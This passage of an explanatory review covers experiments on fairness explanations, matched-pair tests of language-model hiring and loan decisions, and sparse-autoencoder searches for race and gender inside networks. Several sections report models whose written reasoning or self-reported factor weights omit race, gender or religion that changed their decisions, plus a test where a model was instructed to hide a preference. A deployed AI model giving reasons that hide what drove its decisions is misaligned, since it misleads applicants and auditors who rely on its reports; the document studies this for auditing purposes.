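A single fairness rating is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) compared people's ratings of a biased model with ratings of a repaired one. They trained both on the Florida records behind the COMPAS controversy, using race and four other variables to predict reoffending. The repair reduced the weight on race from 0.177 to −0.036, which is close to zero. Each of 160 crowd workers saw one of the two models and rated the fairness of six predictions from 1 to 7. The researchers chose two of the six defendants as borderline cases, in which changing only the defendant's race would have changed the biased model's prediction.

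Participants saw one of four styles of explanation. Two of them described the whole model:

- the weight it gave to each variable, drawn as a row of plus or minus signs
- the share of past defendants in each category, such as an age group, who had the predicted outcome

The other two described the individual case. One listed the changes that would have reversed the prediction, including a change of race where that was enough. The other reported what had happened to past defendants with the same characteristics.

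On average, people rated the biased model less fair than the repaired one, and rated the race-dependent predictions less fair than the others. They distinguished those two kinds of prediction better when the explanation described the case, probably because a list of weights doesn't show when a defendant is so close to the cutoff that race decides the prediction. But the evidence is fairly thin, with about 20 people for each combination of model and explanation style. The list of changes did significantly better than the list of weights (p = 0.02), while the advantage of past cases over weights fell short of statistical significance (p = 0.07).

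A statement that a different race would have changed the prediction gives the result of a matched-pair test in one sentence, and it is about the best possible short explanation of direct bias. But it lowered fairness ratings only among people who already thought it wrong to use race. About a third of participants considered race a fair or neutral variable, and they rated the biased model no less fair than the repaired one. They may have noticed that the model used race and not objected, so fairness ratings alone can't show whether people noticed the bias.

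Dodge and colleagues tested only models that received race as a variable. If the models had used postcode instead, changing the defendant's race would not have changed the prediction, and the most effective of the four styles would not have revealed any bias. A few participants questioned the data behind the model in their comments, which hints that some explanations can help readers notice historical bias. Almost all of these participants had seen one of the two styles that report what happened to past defendants. One suspected that the low share of African Americans who had not reoffended came from biased data. A list of weights gives readers less reason to think about where the records came from.

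### Does a shorter explanation help?

None of these researchers changed the length of an explanation while keeping its content the same. Lünich and Keller (2024) came closer in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Academic Performance Prediction*. They showed 1,047 students in Germany a decision tree for predicting who would drop out of university. The tree had either two levels or up to five, and a note beneath it gave its accuracy as either 65 or 95 per cent.

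Students thought the simpler tree was slightly fairer. The standardised effect was 0.16 for the fairness of the explanation and 0.12 for the fairness of the outcome, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The stated accuracy did not affect either judgement, although students had noticed it.

These results do not show that simple explanations help people find bias, because Lünich and Keller had kept potentially discriminatory data out of the trees, so there was no bias to find. The questions about the explanation also asked whether the reasons were understandable and coherent, which is close to asking whether the tree was simple. The result for outcomes is more troubling. A shorter tree made students a little more willing to agree that "everyone gets what he/she deserves", although its length was no evidence of that. The students were probably not examining the model very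 closely, since they were indifferent to a 30-point drop in accuracy. Still, the effects were small, and a slightly more favorable view of the model is weak evidence that the students were fooled.

Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, found a stronger effect in the opposite direction. Their model predicted that every Black man would fail the bar exam and that everyone else would pass. It was right 93.7 per cent of the time, whereas predicting that everyone would pass would have been right 94.8 per cent of the time.

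Eighty-three participants, divided into three groups, saw eight candidates. The first group saw each candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a line about the computer scientists who had built the model. The second also saw accuracy statistics. The third saw all of that plus charts of the candidate's scores and short profiles of similar candidates. All of this information was true, but none of it revealed that the model used only race and gender.

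The group with the most information agreed with the model 82.6 per cent of the time, compared with 69.5 per cent in the other two groups, and trusted it more than the group with the least information did. In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people reported a problem with race or gender in the predictions. Fewer did so in the other two groups. The group with the least information also rated the model less fair across races, at 3.9 out of 7 compared with 4.8 in each of the other groups, but its ratings for gender and for bias in general did not clearly differ from theirs.

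Longer explanations are therefore not automatically safer, and this is some of the best experimental support for keeping them short. But Correll and colleagues chose the additional material because it was irrelevant. Listing twenty variables that a lender's model really used is different from surrounding a prediction with irrelevant charts. In this case, a complete account of the model would have fitted into one sentence and revealed the bias.

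No one has run the experiment that would answer this question most directly. It would show some people the four largest reasons for a biased model's decisions, show others the twenty largest, and count how many in each group noticed the bias. It would also need a fair model to count false alarms, since a person who suspects every model will catch all the biased ones.

### Crowd workers, counsellors and auditors

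Nearly all of these participants were crowd workers or students who spent less than an hour on an unfamiliar task. The crowd workers saw between 6 and 56 cases, one at a time, and the students saw a single decision tree. Most participants had no reason to look for discrimination. An auditor is looking for it, can compare approval rates across thousands of cases, and can look up which universities are women's colleges, so the experiments probably understate what auditors would find. They are a better guide to what a loan officer or an applicant reading a decision letter would notice, though both have more at stake than a crowd worker.

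Experienced professionals can still interpret an explanation through their own beliefs. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (Wan, Belo and Zejnilović, 2022) reports a field experiment at six job centres of a European employment agency. A model with 95 variables estimated each person's risk of long-term unemployment, and counsellors could accept or change the estimate. At three of the centres, counsellors also saw the six variables that contributed most to the estimate, as measured by SHAP values. The researchers used the counsellors' decisions to infer which facts the counsellors considered important, such as age or receiving a particular benefit.

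The list raised counsellors' confidence in their final assessment by 0.28 points on a five-point scale when at least four of its six variables matched those facts, compared with cases where none matched. Compared with cases that had up to two matches, the difference was 0.03 points. A match is weak evidence that the prediction is right, because the list describes the model and not the labour market.

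Counsellors' own beliefs may also be biased. Non-EU citizenship was one of the facts that led them to raise the model's risk estimate. When they raised an estimate and the list contained at least two such facts, their confidence rose by 0.27 points relative to cases where it contained none. Wan and colleagues did not test whether nationality alone had this effect, or whether the changes were mistaken. They also assigned the lists to whole job centres, so differences between the six offices could account for part of the result. Still, seeing nationality on the model's list gives a counsellor who expects foreigners to stay unemployed a reason to feel more confident rather than to ask whether the model is biased.

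## Do the reasons a language model writes name what changed its decision?

The counsellors and crowd workers read explanations that researchers had prepared. An employer or bank that uses a large language model, a system that generates text in response to written instructions, can ask the model for reasons. The model may give a short rationale with its decision, or write a longer reasoning text (often called a chain of thought) before it answers.

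Anything in an application can affect the decision, including the applicant's name, pronouns and writing style, but either kind of text mentions only some of it, and not necessarily the factors that mattered. An unmentioned factor can also shape the reasoning text, because the model generates that text from the same application. For example, a name might affect whether the text treats ten years in the army as good preparation or as a lack of business experience. The decision would then follow sensibly from the stated reasons, and a reader would have no cause to suspect that the name had mattered.

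### Testing with matched pairs

A matched-pair test can detect such a factor without looking inside the model. The economists Bertrand and Mullainathan used this method on employers by sending them résumés with Black-sounding or white-sounding names. With a language model, the tester can also check whether either of the two reasoning texts mentions the factor that changed.

One pair proves little, because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 applications twice, once with a woman's name and once with a man's. The model makes the same decision both times for 840 of them. It accepts only the woman in 100 pairs and only the man in 60, so the gap is 4 percentage points. If names made no difference, the 160 flips should split about evenly. McNemar's test measures how uneven the split is:

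(100 − 60)² / (100 + 60) = 10

Chance alone gives a value of 10 or more about once in 640 tests, so the names almost certainly affected the model's decisions. But they may have caused as few as 40 of the 160 flips. The other 120 could be due to chance, with no hidden cause that the reasoning text could have included.

### Job applicants at Meta and General Motors

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) made matched pairs from 111 real information technology résumés, changing only names and pronouns, and asked each model whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included one of four warnings against bias, and the results below are averages over the four warnings.

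With a bare prompt, four open models showed racial gaps of about 2 points or less. The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its locations and a description of its culture from its careers page. Mistral Small 24B's racial gap rose from 2 points to 11. Across all models and settings, differences in interview rates reached 12 points. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The gap persisted when the researchers deleted every phrase about diversity from Meta's description of itself.

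When GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered only yes or no, Meta's description produced racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gaps disappeared when the models had to write one or two sentences of reasoning first, but returned when the prompt also limited acceptances to about the top 10 per cent of candidates. That last test used Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of Claude 4 Sonnet, because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone.

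Karvonen and Marks searched the written justifications for keywords and had GPT-4o review them, and neither method found any mention of race or gender. They then examined the longer reasoning of Claude 4 Sonnet in a setting where it chose Black and female candidates 10 to 11 points more often. The decision flipped for 63 résumés, and the reasoning did not acknowledge either factor in any of them. Some of those flips may have been due to chance, but chance would not produce a gap of 10 to 11 points.

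One of these résumés described about 20 years of military IT work and a degree in electrical engineering. It earned an interview under the name Tamika Williams, with female pronouns, but not under the name Todd Baker, with male pronouns. Both reasoning texts included the same concerns about a government background and an unpolished résumé. According to the text about Williams, the skills would transfer and the format mattered little, while according to the one about Baker, the same weaknesses probably put him outside the top tier. Each text is plausible by itself, and the double standard shows only when the two are compared, which a rejected applicant could not do because they would see only one.

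The models also responded to a proxy for race. The researchers removed names and added membership of an alumni network from either a historically Black university, such as Howard, or a mostly white one, such as Georgetown. Several models favoured the candidates from the Black universities. The universities differ in more than race, but the gap shrank when the researchers edited the models' internal activity associated with race, so race was probably part of the cause.

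### An automated search for unmentioned factors

Karvonen and Marks had to decide in advance to look for race and gender. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, built a program that proposes its own suspects. It works in four steps:

1. It sorts the applications into ten groups of similar cases and takes three from each. A language model reads these 30 and suggests factors that might sway a biased judge. It does not see any decisions by the model under test.
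2. A second language model writes two versions of each application, one with more of the factor and one with less. A third checks that nothing else of importance changed. This check removed 42 per cent of the proposed factors.
3. The program drops any factor that the tested model's reasoning openly cites in more than 30 per cent of ordinary cases.
4. It runs the pairs, starting with about 200 applications and doubling the number at each stage. It drops factors that the reasoning cites in more than 30 per cent of flipped pairs, and applies McNemar's test to the rest.

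Testing 100 factors that have no effect at the usual 5 per cent threshold would produce about five false positives. The program therefore divides the 5 per cent by the number of factors. With 100 factors, the result of McNemar's test has to exceed about 12, so the 4-point gap in the example above, which gave a value of 10, would not pass. The threshold is stricter in the early stages, because checking the data repeatedly makes false positives more likely. The program also stops testing factors that have less than a 1 per cent chance of passing. These precautions make its findings more credible, but it will miss many small effects.

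Arcuschin and colleagues applied the search to seven models from 2025: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, QwQ-32B, Grok 4.1 Fast and two sizes of Gemma 3. The models judged 1,336 résumés, 2,500 artificial loan applications and 1,500 artificial university applications. The search found 52 unmentioned effects, averaging 3.4 percentage points, though some came from testing the same factor in different ways. The table shows how many of the seven models had each effect and its size in percentage points.

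| Who did better | Hiring | Loans | University admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 5 models (2.8–5.1) | 5 models (1.5–2.8) | 3 models (2.6–6.0) |
| Black or other minority applicants | 5 models (2.7–5.1) | 2 models (2.0–6.0) | 4 models (2.6–5.8) |
| Members of minority religions | none found | 1 model (3.7) | none found |
| People who wrote correct English | none found | 3 models (2.1–4.8) | none found |
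| People who wrote formally | none found | 2 models (3.3–4.4) | none found |
| Spanish speakers | 1 model (4.0) | none found | none found |

Women did better whether the program was testing for a preference for men or for women, so the result does not depend on the question's framing. The language effects were new, and they matter because errors in English can be a proxy for where someone was born.

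The researchers tested the search by instructing Gemma 3 27B to favour certain loan applicants and either hide the preference or state it. The search found 34 of the 40 hidden preferences and correctly excluded all 40 stated ones.

### Religion, ethnicity and the same set of finances

In the paper's main example, Claude Sonnet 4 received two loan applications with identical finances but a different sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one and approved the other. In its reasoning for the rejection, it treated the ratio of debt to income as a decisive problem. In its reasoning for the approval, it found that good credit outweighed that ratio, and it didn't cite religion in either case. Over 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but it cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the cases where changing the applicant's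 religion changed the decision.

That percentage may understate how often the model disclosed religion's influence. The reported significance level implies about 350 flips, but the surplus in favour of minority religions was only about 92. If the other flips were chance, religion changed about 92 decisions. The model cited religion in its reasoning for about 43 flips, so if all 43 were among those 92, it named the true cause nearly half the time. A model could cite religion in every decision that religion changed and still stay below the 30 per cent limit, because 92 is only about 26 per cent of 350.

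The results for ethnicity are much harder to explain away. The same model approved applicants 6 points more often when they were described as belonging to an ethnic minority. The figures imply about 150 flips and a surplus of 89, but ethnicity was cited in the reasoning for just 1.7 per cent of flips, or two or three. Almost every decision that ethnicity changed therefore came with reasons that didn't mention it. One applicant, a janitor, reported an income of $156,564. When he was described as Caucasian, the model's reasons were that the income was implausible for a janitor and that fraud was possible. When he was described as African American, the reasons included his strong income, and the model approved the loan.

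### Biased answers without biased reasoning

Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, looked for prejudice in the reasoning itself. They tested five small models on BBQ, a set of questions that invite stereotyped answers, for example by asking who committed a crime when the story gives no evidence. Biased reasoning and biased answers tended to occur together, but the correlation was below 0.6 for every kind of bias. For age, nationality and socioeconomic status, it ranged from about 0.30 to 0.56. Even at 0.56, bias in the reasoning accounts for only about 31 per cent of the variation in biased answers.

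The true link may be stronger, because the measurements were crude. Another language model judged whether the reasoning was biased, and any wrong answer counted as biased, whatever the mistake. The reasoning also had some influence on the answers, which generally became fairer when the researchers put unbiased reasoning from the same model into the prompt.

In *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026) classified more than 27,000 reasoning texts that five open models wrote in response to questions about gender, where the right answer was always that nobody could tell. The reasoning was about as logically coherent when the model chose a biased answer as when it declined to choose. Openly sexist statements were only one of several patterns that accompanied biased answers. In another, the answer contradicted the reasoning or looked random. A monitor that searches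 for prejudiced statements or bad logic would therefore miss many of these cases.

### Asking the model to weigh each factor

A company could instead ask a model to score how much each part of a question influenced its answer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, asked five models to do this on a scale from 0 to 1. The models included Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which are newer than those in the hiring and loan tests. The researchers then changed each part three times and counted how often the answer changed. On questions from BBQ, the models often scored identity factors such as race and gender lower than their measured influence.

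The paper's gender example is less convincing. In the story, Helen does badly on the maths questions in a job interview and John does well. DeepSeek-V4-Pro correctly answered that John was good at maths, and gave the candidates' gender a weight of 0 and their behaviour a weight of 1. In the test, changing the genders altered the answer, while changing the behaviour did not. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model's report hid the influence of gender.

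But if Helen and John trade places, Helen becomes the one who did well, so an unbiased model should change its answer too. Swapping their behaviour should produce the same story, yet the answer stayed the same, so at least one of the substitutions probably failed. The paper's example of an honest report, about a truck driver caught with heroin and a judge whose bag set off a false alarm, has a similar flaw. Exchanging their identities should have changed the answer, but it didn't. Either the exchange failed or the model blamed the truck driver regardless.

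The paper's argument about how to check such reports is sounder. Suppose changing a factor alters the answer half the time. An auditor tries three changes and penalises the squared difference between the reported weight and the measured one. Even an honest report of 0.5 receives an average penalty of 0.5 × 0.5 / 3 = 0.083, because three trials give an imprecise measurement. If the auditor checks factors in proportion to their reported weight, a report of 0 receives no penalty, since the auditor never checks that factor. If the auditor chooses factors at random, a report of 0 receives an average penalty of 0.25 + 0.083 = 0.333 when the auditor checks that factor, so the honest report has the lower average penalty.

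In a simulation, an agent that only maximised its score hid 37 per cent of factors under the first rule and none under the second. When a tenth of the checks were set aside for factors chosen regardless of the report, about 98 per cent of reports were truthful. Real models followed these incentives closely when the prompt listed the payoffs, but much less closely when they had to work out the payoffs themselves. Even when a model is not hiding factors strategically, an auditor who tests only the factors named in a short explanation will not test a proxy that the explanation leaves out.

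### Does asking for reasons make decisions fairer?

A written rationale might still be worthwhile if it made the model more careful. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, using 18 models and résumés designed for Singapore. The résumés had the same qualifications and no names, but listed languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian men or women.

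These details formed a combined proxy of the kind described earlier. Gemini 3 Flash could infer almost nothing about a candidate's gender from languages alone. Its score for identifying gender, where 1 is perfect, was 0.47 with languages only, 0.77 with activities added, 0.86 with volunteering and 0.98 with hobbies.

Each model judged the candidates twice, once giving only a verdict and once writing two or three sentences of explanation first. When models compared two résumés directly, the gap between the best-treated and worst-treated groups averaged 6.5 points without an explanation and 7.2 with one. When they scored résumés for a shortlist, the gap rose from 6.3 to 7.2 points. Some models became fairer and others less fair, and the overall pattern was not statistically significant. The results are weak evidence that explanations increase bias, and they give no good reason to expect explanations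 to reduce it.

Chinese and Caucasian men generally did best, whereas Karvonen and Marks found a preference for women and Black candidates. These results do not contradict each other, because the studies used different countries, groups and signals, but they show that an auditor cannot assume which group a model will favour.

Longer reasoning also has mixed effects. *Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (2026) tested matched pairs on the same models with and without reasoning. Some pairs got different decisions only without reasoning, but more did only with it. Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason, with a related model without that training. On loans, the search found the same number of unmentioned effects in both.

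### When the reasoning does name the factor

Reasoning texts sometimes reveal bias. *Does Thinking Help Fairness?* gives an example in which a model treated two people alike without reasoning but differently with it, and the text showed the biased thinking. In loan decisions, Arcuschin and colleagues reported an unmentioned effect of religion only for Claude Sonnet 4. They excluded the other six models for that factor because those models' reasoning cited religion.

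Of the seven models, Grok 4.1 Fast most often mentioned such factors in its reasoning. It cited one factor related to race in 67.5 per cent of ordinary cases, compared with 6 per cent for GPT-4.1. In admissions, Grok's reasoning sometimes counted an applicant's background as a benefit to diversity, which a reviewer could see and dispute. In loan decisions, it tended to call the applicant's background irrelevant, which the search still counts as a mention. If race affected the decision anyway, such a dismissal would mislead readers more than leaving race out, because they would read that race had played no part.

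Written reasoning may also reveal more about how a model reached its answer when the task is harder. A model can judge a résumé without writing anything down, so its reasons may justify a decision it would have reached anyway. But it may need written steps to get the answer to a long calculation. Karvonen and Marks suggest that the reasoning is more likely to reflect the real process in such cases, and Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that this makes it useful for monitoring.

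This is a good reason not to generalise from résumés to every use of language models, but lending and hiring decisions look more like the résumé task. Arcuschin and colleagues also point out that even when a model needs its written steps, those steps may leave out something that influenced the answer. A model might have to write out an applicant's debts to add them up, and still treat the same total more leniently when the applicant's name is Tamika. Most of the matched-pair results also come from models released in 2025 or earlier, so the rates may differ in current models.

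### Systematic effects and unfair ones

A matched-pair test shows that a factor changed decisions, not whether it should have. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic effect and treat their findings as candidates for an audit. An employer might defend a preference for Spanish speakers if the job involved Spanish-speaking customers, though the job descriptions in the test listed no language skills. A lender would find it much harder to defend approving a holiday loan because the applicant wrote about the holiday in formal English.

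People also disagree about preferences for women and minorities, which some see as a remedy for past exclusion and others as discrimination. One of the four warnings in Karvonen and Marks' tests explicitly ruled out discrimination in favour of or against historically disadvantaged groups. An employer who gave that instruction would want to know that the model was not following it, whatever others thought of such preferences.

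*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) argues that an applicant who learns she would have been offered an interview had she been white has grounds to demand that the employer revoke the decision. It adds that deciding when a change in a protected attribute amounts to discrimination is legally and philosophically complex, partly because models can use proxies for the attribute. A rejected applicant can seldom make this argument, because she would need to know the model's decision on an application identical except for race, and usually only the employer can run that test.

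## Can a few internal features show where a network encodes race or gender?

A matched-pair test can show that a name changed a decision, but not where in the model it had its effect. Someone with access to the model can look for that in its internal activity, the numbers that a neural network computes at each layer as it processes an input. Researchers have to decide in advance to look for race if they want to edit the activity associated with it, as Karvonen and Marks did. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activity as a small number of active internal features, and a person reading those features might find a source of bias that nobody had suspected.

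### From activity to labelled features

The individual numbers in the activity, called neurons, often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to read. A sparse autoencoder replaces them with a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero. Its first part, the encoder, computes the list:

f(x) = ReLU(Wx + c)

Here x is the activity at one layer, W and c are numbers learned in training, and ReLU turns every negative result into zero. The second part, the decoder, uses the list to rebuild the activity:

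x̂ = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + fₘvₘ + b

Each v is a direction in the network's activity that belongs to one internal feature, each f is the strength of that feature on this input, and b is a constant. Training looks for the values that minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

The first term measures how badly the decoder rebuilds the activity. The second is the L1 penalty from lasso, applied to internal features instead of variables. Another common design drops the penalty and keeps only the K strongest features for each input, just as a bank prints only its four largest reasons.

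Training produces numbered features without labels. To label one, a person or a language model reads the texts on which it is most active, and may also check which words the network predicts differently when the feature is switched off. The labels can be wrong. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that picked out Italian subjects almost perfectly (AUC 0.989) but had the label "names of researchers and scientific authors". Another feature responded to the words "living room" in English but not in French, so its label, which was about living rooms, was too broad.

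### What the features leave out

A sparse autoencoder can lose information in the same ways as a short list of reasons. Suppose the sparsity penalty λ is 1 and the features' directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. If the activity contains an amount a of some direction, the best strength for that feature is a − 0.5, or zero if a is below 0.5. A loan amount that contributes 3 units gets a strength of 2.5. An applicant's name that contributes 0.4 units gets a strength of zero, so its influence stays in the part of the activity that the decoder fails to rebuild.

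That remainder can matter. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) reports that it made up 1 to 15 per cent of the variation in the activity of a small language model, Pythia-70M. Removing it from the main stream of activity between layers severely damaged the model's performance at matching verbs to their subjects.

Information about race or gender can also be spread across many features, too thinly to notice, like the proxy made of twenty small credit variables. If changing an applicant's name shifts 100 features slightly, a reader who inspects only the top few may see almost nothing, even if all 100 together reveal the change.

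### Removing gender from a profession classifier

The best-known success with sparse features concerns gender. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on short biographies of professors and nurses, deliberately choosing a sample in which every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. Because profession and gender matched perfectly, the classifier could not learn from these examples which of the two to rely on. They then tested it on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

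To find out what the classifier relied on, they estimated how much its error would change if they set each feature to zero, and identified 67 influential features. They read the texts that activated each one and switched off the 55 they judged irrelevant to profession, such as features that promoted words associated with women. In an optional last step, they retrained the classifier on the same skewed biographies with the 55 features still off.

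| Classifier | Right profession | Answer matched gender | Right profession in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features off | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features off, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons off | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced biographies | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

A classifier that ignored gender would score about 50 per cent in the middle column. After retraining, the edited classifier was nearly as good as one trained on balanced data, although the researchers had used no balanced data to edit it. Switching off 55 neurons worked much less well, even though the researchers used balanced data to choose them.

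This is good evidence that a readable list of features can expose a source of bias and let people remove it, though the case was an easy one. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a critique whose title refers to the editing method (SHIFT) and the collection of biographies (Bias in Bios), reports that no features were needed. Deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the skewed biographies and then training a new classifier gave 93.7 per cent accuracy overall and 89.2 per cent in the worst group. That result came from an earlier layer than the one Marks and colleagues had used. At their layer, the same deletion gave only 86.5 per cent overall. In the original experiment, switching off only the ten features closest to the input words achieved most of the improvement.

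So the features mostly stood for particular words. They can still be useful despite the critique, because a person reading the 67 features could discover that the model uses gender, whereas someone must already suspect this to think of deleting pronouns. But a loan application or résumé often reveals gender through hobbies, career gaps or the name of a college, and success with pronouns is weak evidence that a short list of features would expose those clues.

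### Mortgage applications that differ only in names

Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, looked for race in a harder setting. They wrote 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. The two applications in each pair had the same income, credit score, loan and county, but one had a typically white name and the other a typically Black name. They then had Gemma 3 12B, an open language model from Google, approve or refuse each application.

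The model approved 27.27 per cent of the applications with white names and 27.13 per cent of those with Black names, a difference of two applications. Only 22 pairs got different decisions. In 12 of them the model approved only the white-named applicant, and in 10 only the Black-named applicant, about the split chance would produce.

The model's activity still differed between the two versions. Tripathy and Buckmann averaged that difference over all the pairs to get a direction associated with race at each layer. They then added the direction to the model's activity as it read applications from 32 white-named applicants whom it had approved. At some of the middle layers, adding 40 times the average difference turned almost all 32 approvals into refusals.

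The average difference was only about 1 per cent of the size of the activity, so multiplying it by 40 made a very large change, about 40 per cent of the size of the activity itself. Differences between two sets of names from the same racial group reversed far fewer decisions when multiplied by the same numbers, which suggests that race mattered. But those differences were also smaller, so they changed the activity less. The experiment shows that the model holds information related to race that can affect its decisions when amplified, but not that this information affected any decision at its normal strength.

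Tripathy and Buckmann then searched for the same information with sparse autoencoders at four of the model's 48 layers. They estimated how much each feature's strength changed with the race suggested by the name, holding the financial details and county constant, and ranked the features by the size of that change. None of the top features had a meaning related to race.

They offer two explanations. Information about race may be spread over many features, with no single feature representing it. Or their autoencoders, with about 16,000 features each, may have been too small to have a feature for race. The second explanation is plausible because the difference is so small. Autoencoders are trained to minimize squared error, and a difference of 1 per cent in size is only 0.01 per cent when squared, so an autoencoder could ignore it with almost no increase in error.

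The labels could also be the problem. Some features responded differently to the two sets of names, but their labels described something else. Labels are based on the texts that activate a feature most strongly, so they may miss what it does at lower strengths. A simple classifier trained only on the rebuilt activity would help narrow down the cause. If it could tell the two sets of names apart, the autoencoder had kept the information, but it was either spread across features or mislabelled. Otherwise, the information was in the remainder, which the autoencoder did not rebuild.

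This search did not hide a source of bias in the sense used so far, because race had no measurable effect on the model's decisions. An auditor who relied only on the features would have been right about the 1,500 pairs by luck, but would have wrongly concluded that the model held no information about race.

### Speaking tests and first languages

*Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* (Labroo, Qian and Knill, 2026) measured how a sparse autoencoder affects evidence of bias in automatic graders for spoken English. The study examined two graders on recordings of 1,657 people taking a business English test. The grader built on the language model BERT used only a transcript, while the one built on the speech model Whisper also used the audio.

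For each attribute, such as having Dutch as a first language, they trained a simple classifier to identify the speakers who had it from the grader's internal activity. The classifier gave them a direction that pointed from other speakers towards Dutch speakers. They compared it with the direction in which the activity would have to move to raise the predicted score:

B = average over speakers of (1 − cosine of the angle between the two directions)

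If the directions are at right angles, B is 1, and making the activity more "Dutch" does not change the score. Doing so raises the score if B is below 1 and lowers it if B is above 1.

In the last layer examined in the BERT grader, B for Dutch speakers was 0.52, a strong effect. When the classifier was trained on sparse features and its direction was translated back into the original activity, B rose to 0.92, but the average cosine fell from 0.48 to 0.08, a loss of five sixths of the signal. The sparse features also made it easier to identify speakers' attributes, including some first languages that the classifier could not detect at all in the original activity. An auditor using the features would have learned more about which speaker attributes the grader encoded, but less about whether that information affected the speakers' scores.

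Labroo and colleagues attribute the weaker signal to how an autoencoder is trained: it learns to rebuild activity and has no reason to preserve the parts that matter most to the score. Another possible explanation is that the original direction mixed being Dutch with speaking good English, since human examiners had also given Dutch speakers higher marks, by 0.82 points on a six-point scale. A representation that separated the two would rightly weaken the signal. However, the signal for reaching at least a basic level of English, which ought to raise the score, weakened too, with B going from 0.46 to 0.67, and this counts against the second explanation.

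However, the loss varied between speaker groups and layers. In the same layer, B for Gujarati speakers rose from 1.10 to 1.15, slightly further from 1, though it varied a lot between repeated runs. In the widest layer of the Whisper grader, which had 2,048 numbers instead of 20, B for Dutch speakers stayed at 0.96. The problem was worst in the small layer near the output, where the bias analysis had also found its clearest signals. Labroo and colleagues suggest training autoencoders to preserve the grader's score as well as its activity.

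### Sparse features against simple probes

An auditor who already knows which attribute to look for may do better with a probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the network's activity, than with sparse features. Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a historical figure was male or whether a headline had run on the front page. To test sparse features, they trained probes on up to 128 of them, choosing those whose average strength differed most between the two answers.

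One study tested whether adding sparse probes to ordinary ones would improve a researcher's results. With plenty of data, the researcher would have chosen a sparse probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, which would have made results slightly worse on average. Sparse probes gave no average advantage when examples were few, unevenly divided between classes or mislabelled, and they often did worse than ordinary probes when the test texts differed from the training texts.

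Gender was one of the better cases, because a single feature carried the information and its label was accurate. The feature that best identified male historical figures was labeled "references to female individuals". But that task asked about the gender of a famous person, which is far more explicit than gender implied by a first name in a mortgage application.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found more direct evidence that autoencoders discard useful information. They tried to detect harmful requests to a chatbot, including kinds of request that had not appeared in training. Ordinary probes did this almost perfectly. No single autoencoder feature was enough, and combinations of about 20 features worked on familiar kinds of request but did clearly worse on new ones. Ordinary probes also did much worse on new kinds of request when the researchers trained them on the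 autoencoder's reconstruction of the network's activity, which suggests that the missing information was in the part the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

These comparisons favour probes partly because the researcher already knows what to look for. A probe for gender will never reveal that a model has begun to penalise people for their religion. Smith and colleagues did find features helpful for discovering unanticipated patterns, because the features quickly exposed accidental formatting differences between the harmful and harmless requests. Kantamneni and colleagues also used features to make such discoveries. For example, they found that in one set of texts, the punctuation at the end revealed whether a person or a machine had written them. They then found they could have reached the same conclusions by looking at what most activated an ordinary probe.

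Results like these led Smith and colleagues to give sparse autoencoders lower priority. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, described the team's broader move towards practical problems. Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that the team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into readable components, and now concentrates on work likely to help with AI safety within about 18 months. One reason is a concern that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, which makes their written reasoning less useful for catching problems. A change of priorities is only weak evidence about whether sparse features can reveal race, since a team may leave a line of research because it is slow.

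Anthropic researchers have also tried replacing the list of features with prose. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe internal activity in words and another to rebuild the activity from the description. The descriptions can mention a user's gender or occupation when the model could infer it from the conversation. But the training rewards descriptions for helping to rebuild the activity, not directly for being true. A paragraph is also still a short explanation, and could omit a small difference caused by a name as easily as a list could.

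### Larger dictionaries and newer models

The mortgage search used a small sparse autoencoder, so its results may not hold for larger ones. Size made little difference in tests by Kantamneni and colleagues, whose autoencoders had between 16,000 and 1 million features. Their results did improve when more features could be active at once, which suggests that sparsity itself is part of the problem. However, most of their tasks concerned things that a text states or strongly implies. Detecting a faint signal from a name may require a larger autoencoder, and we can't rule that out without repeating the mortgage search with one.

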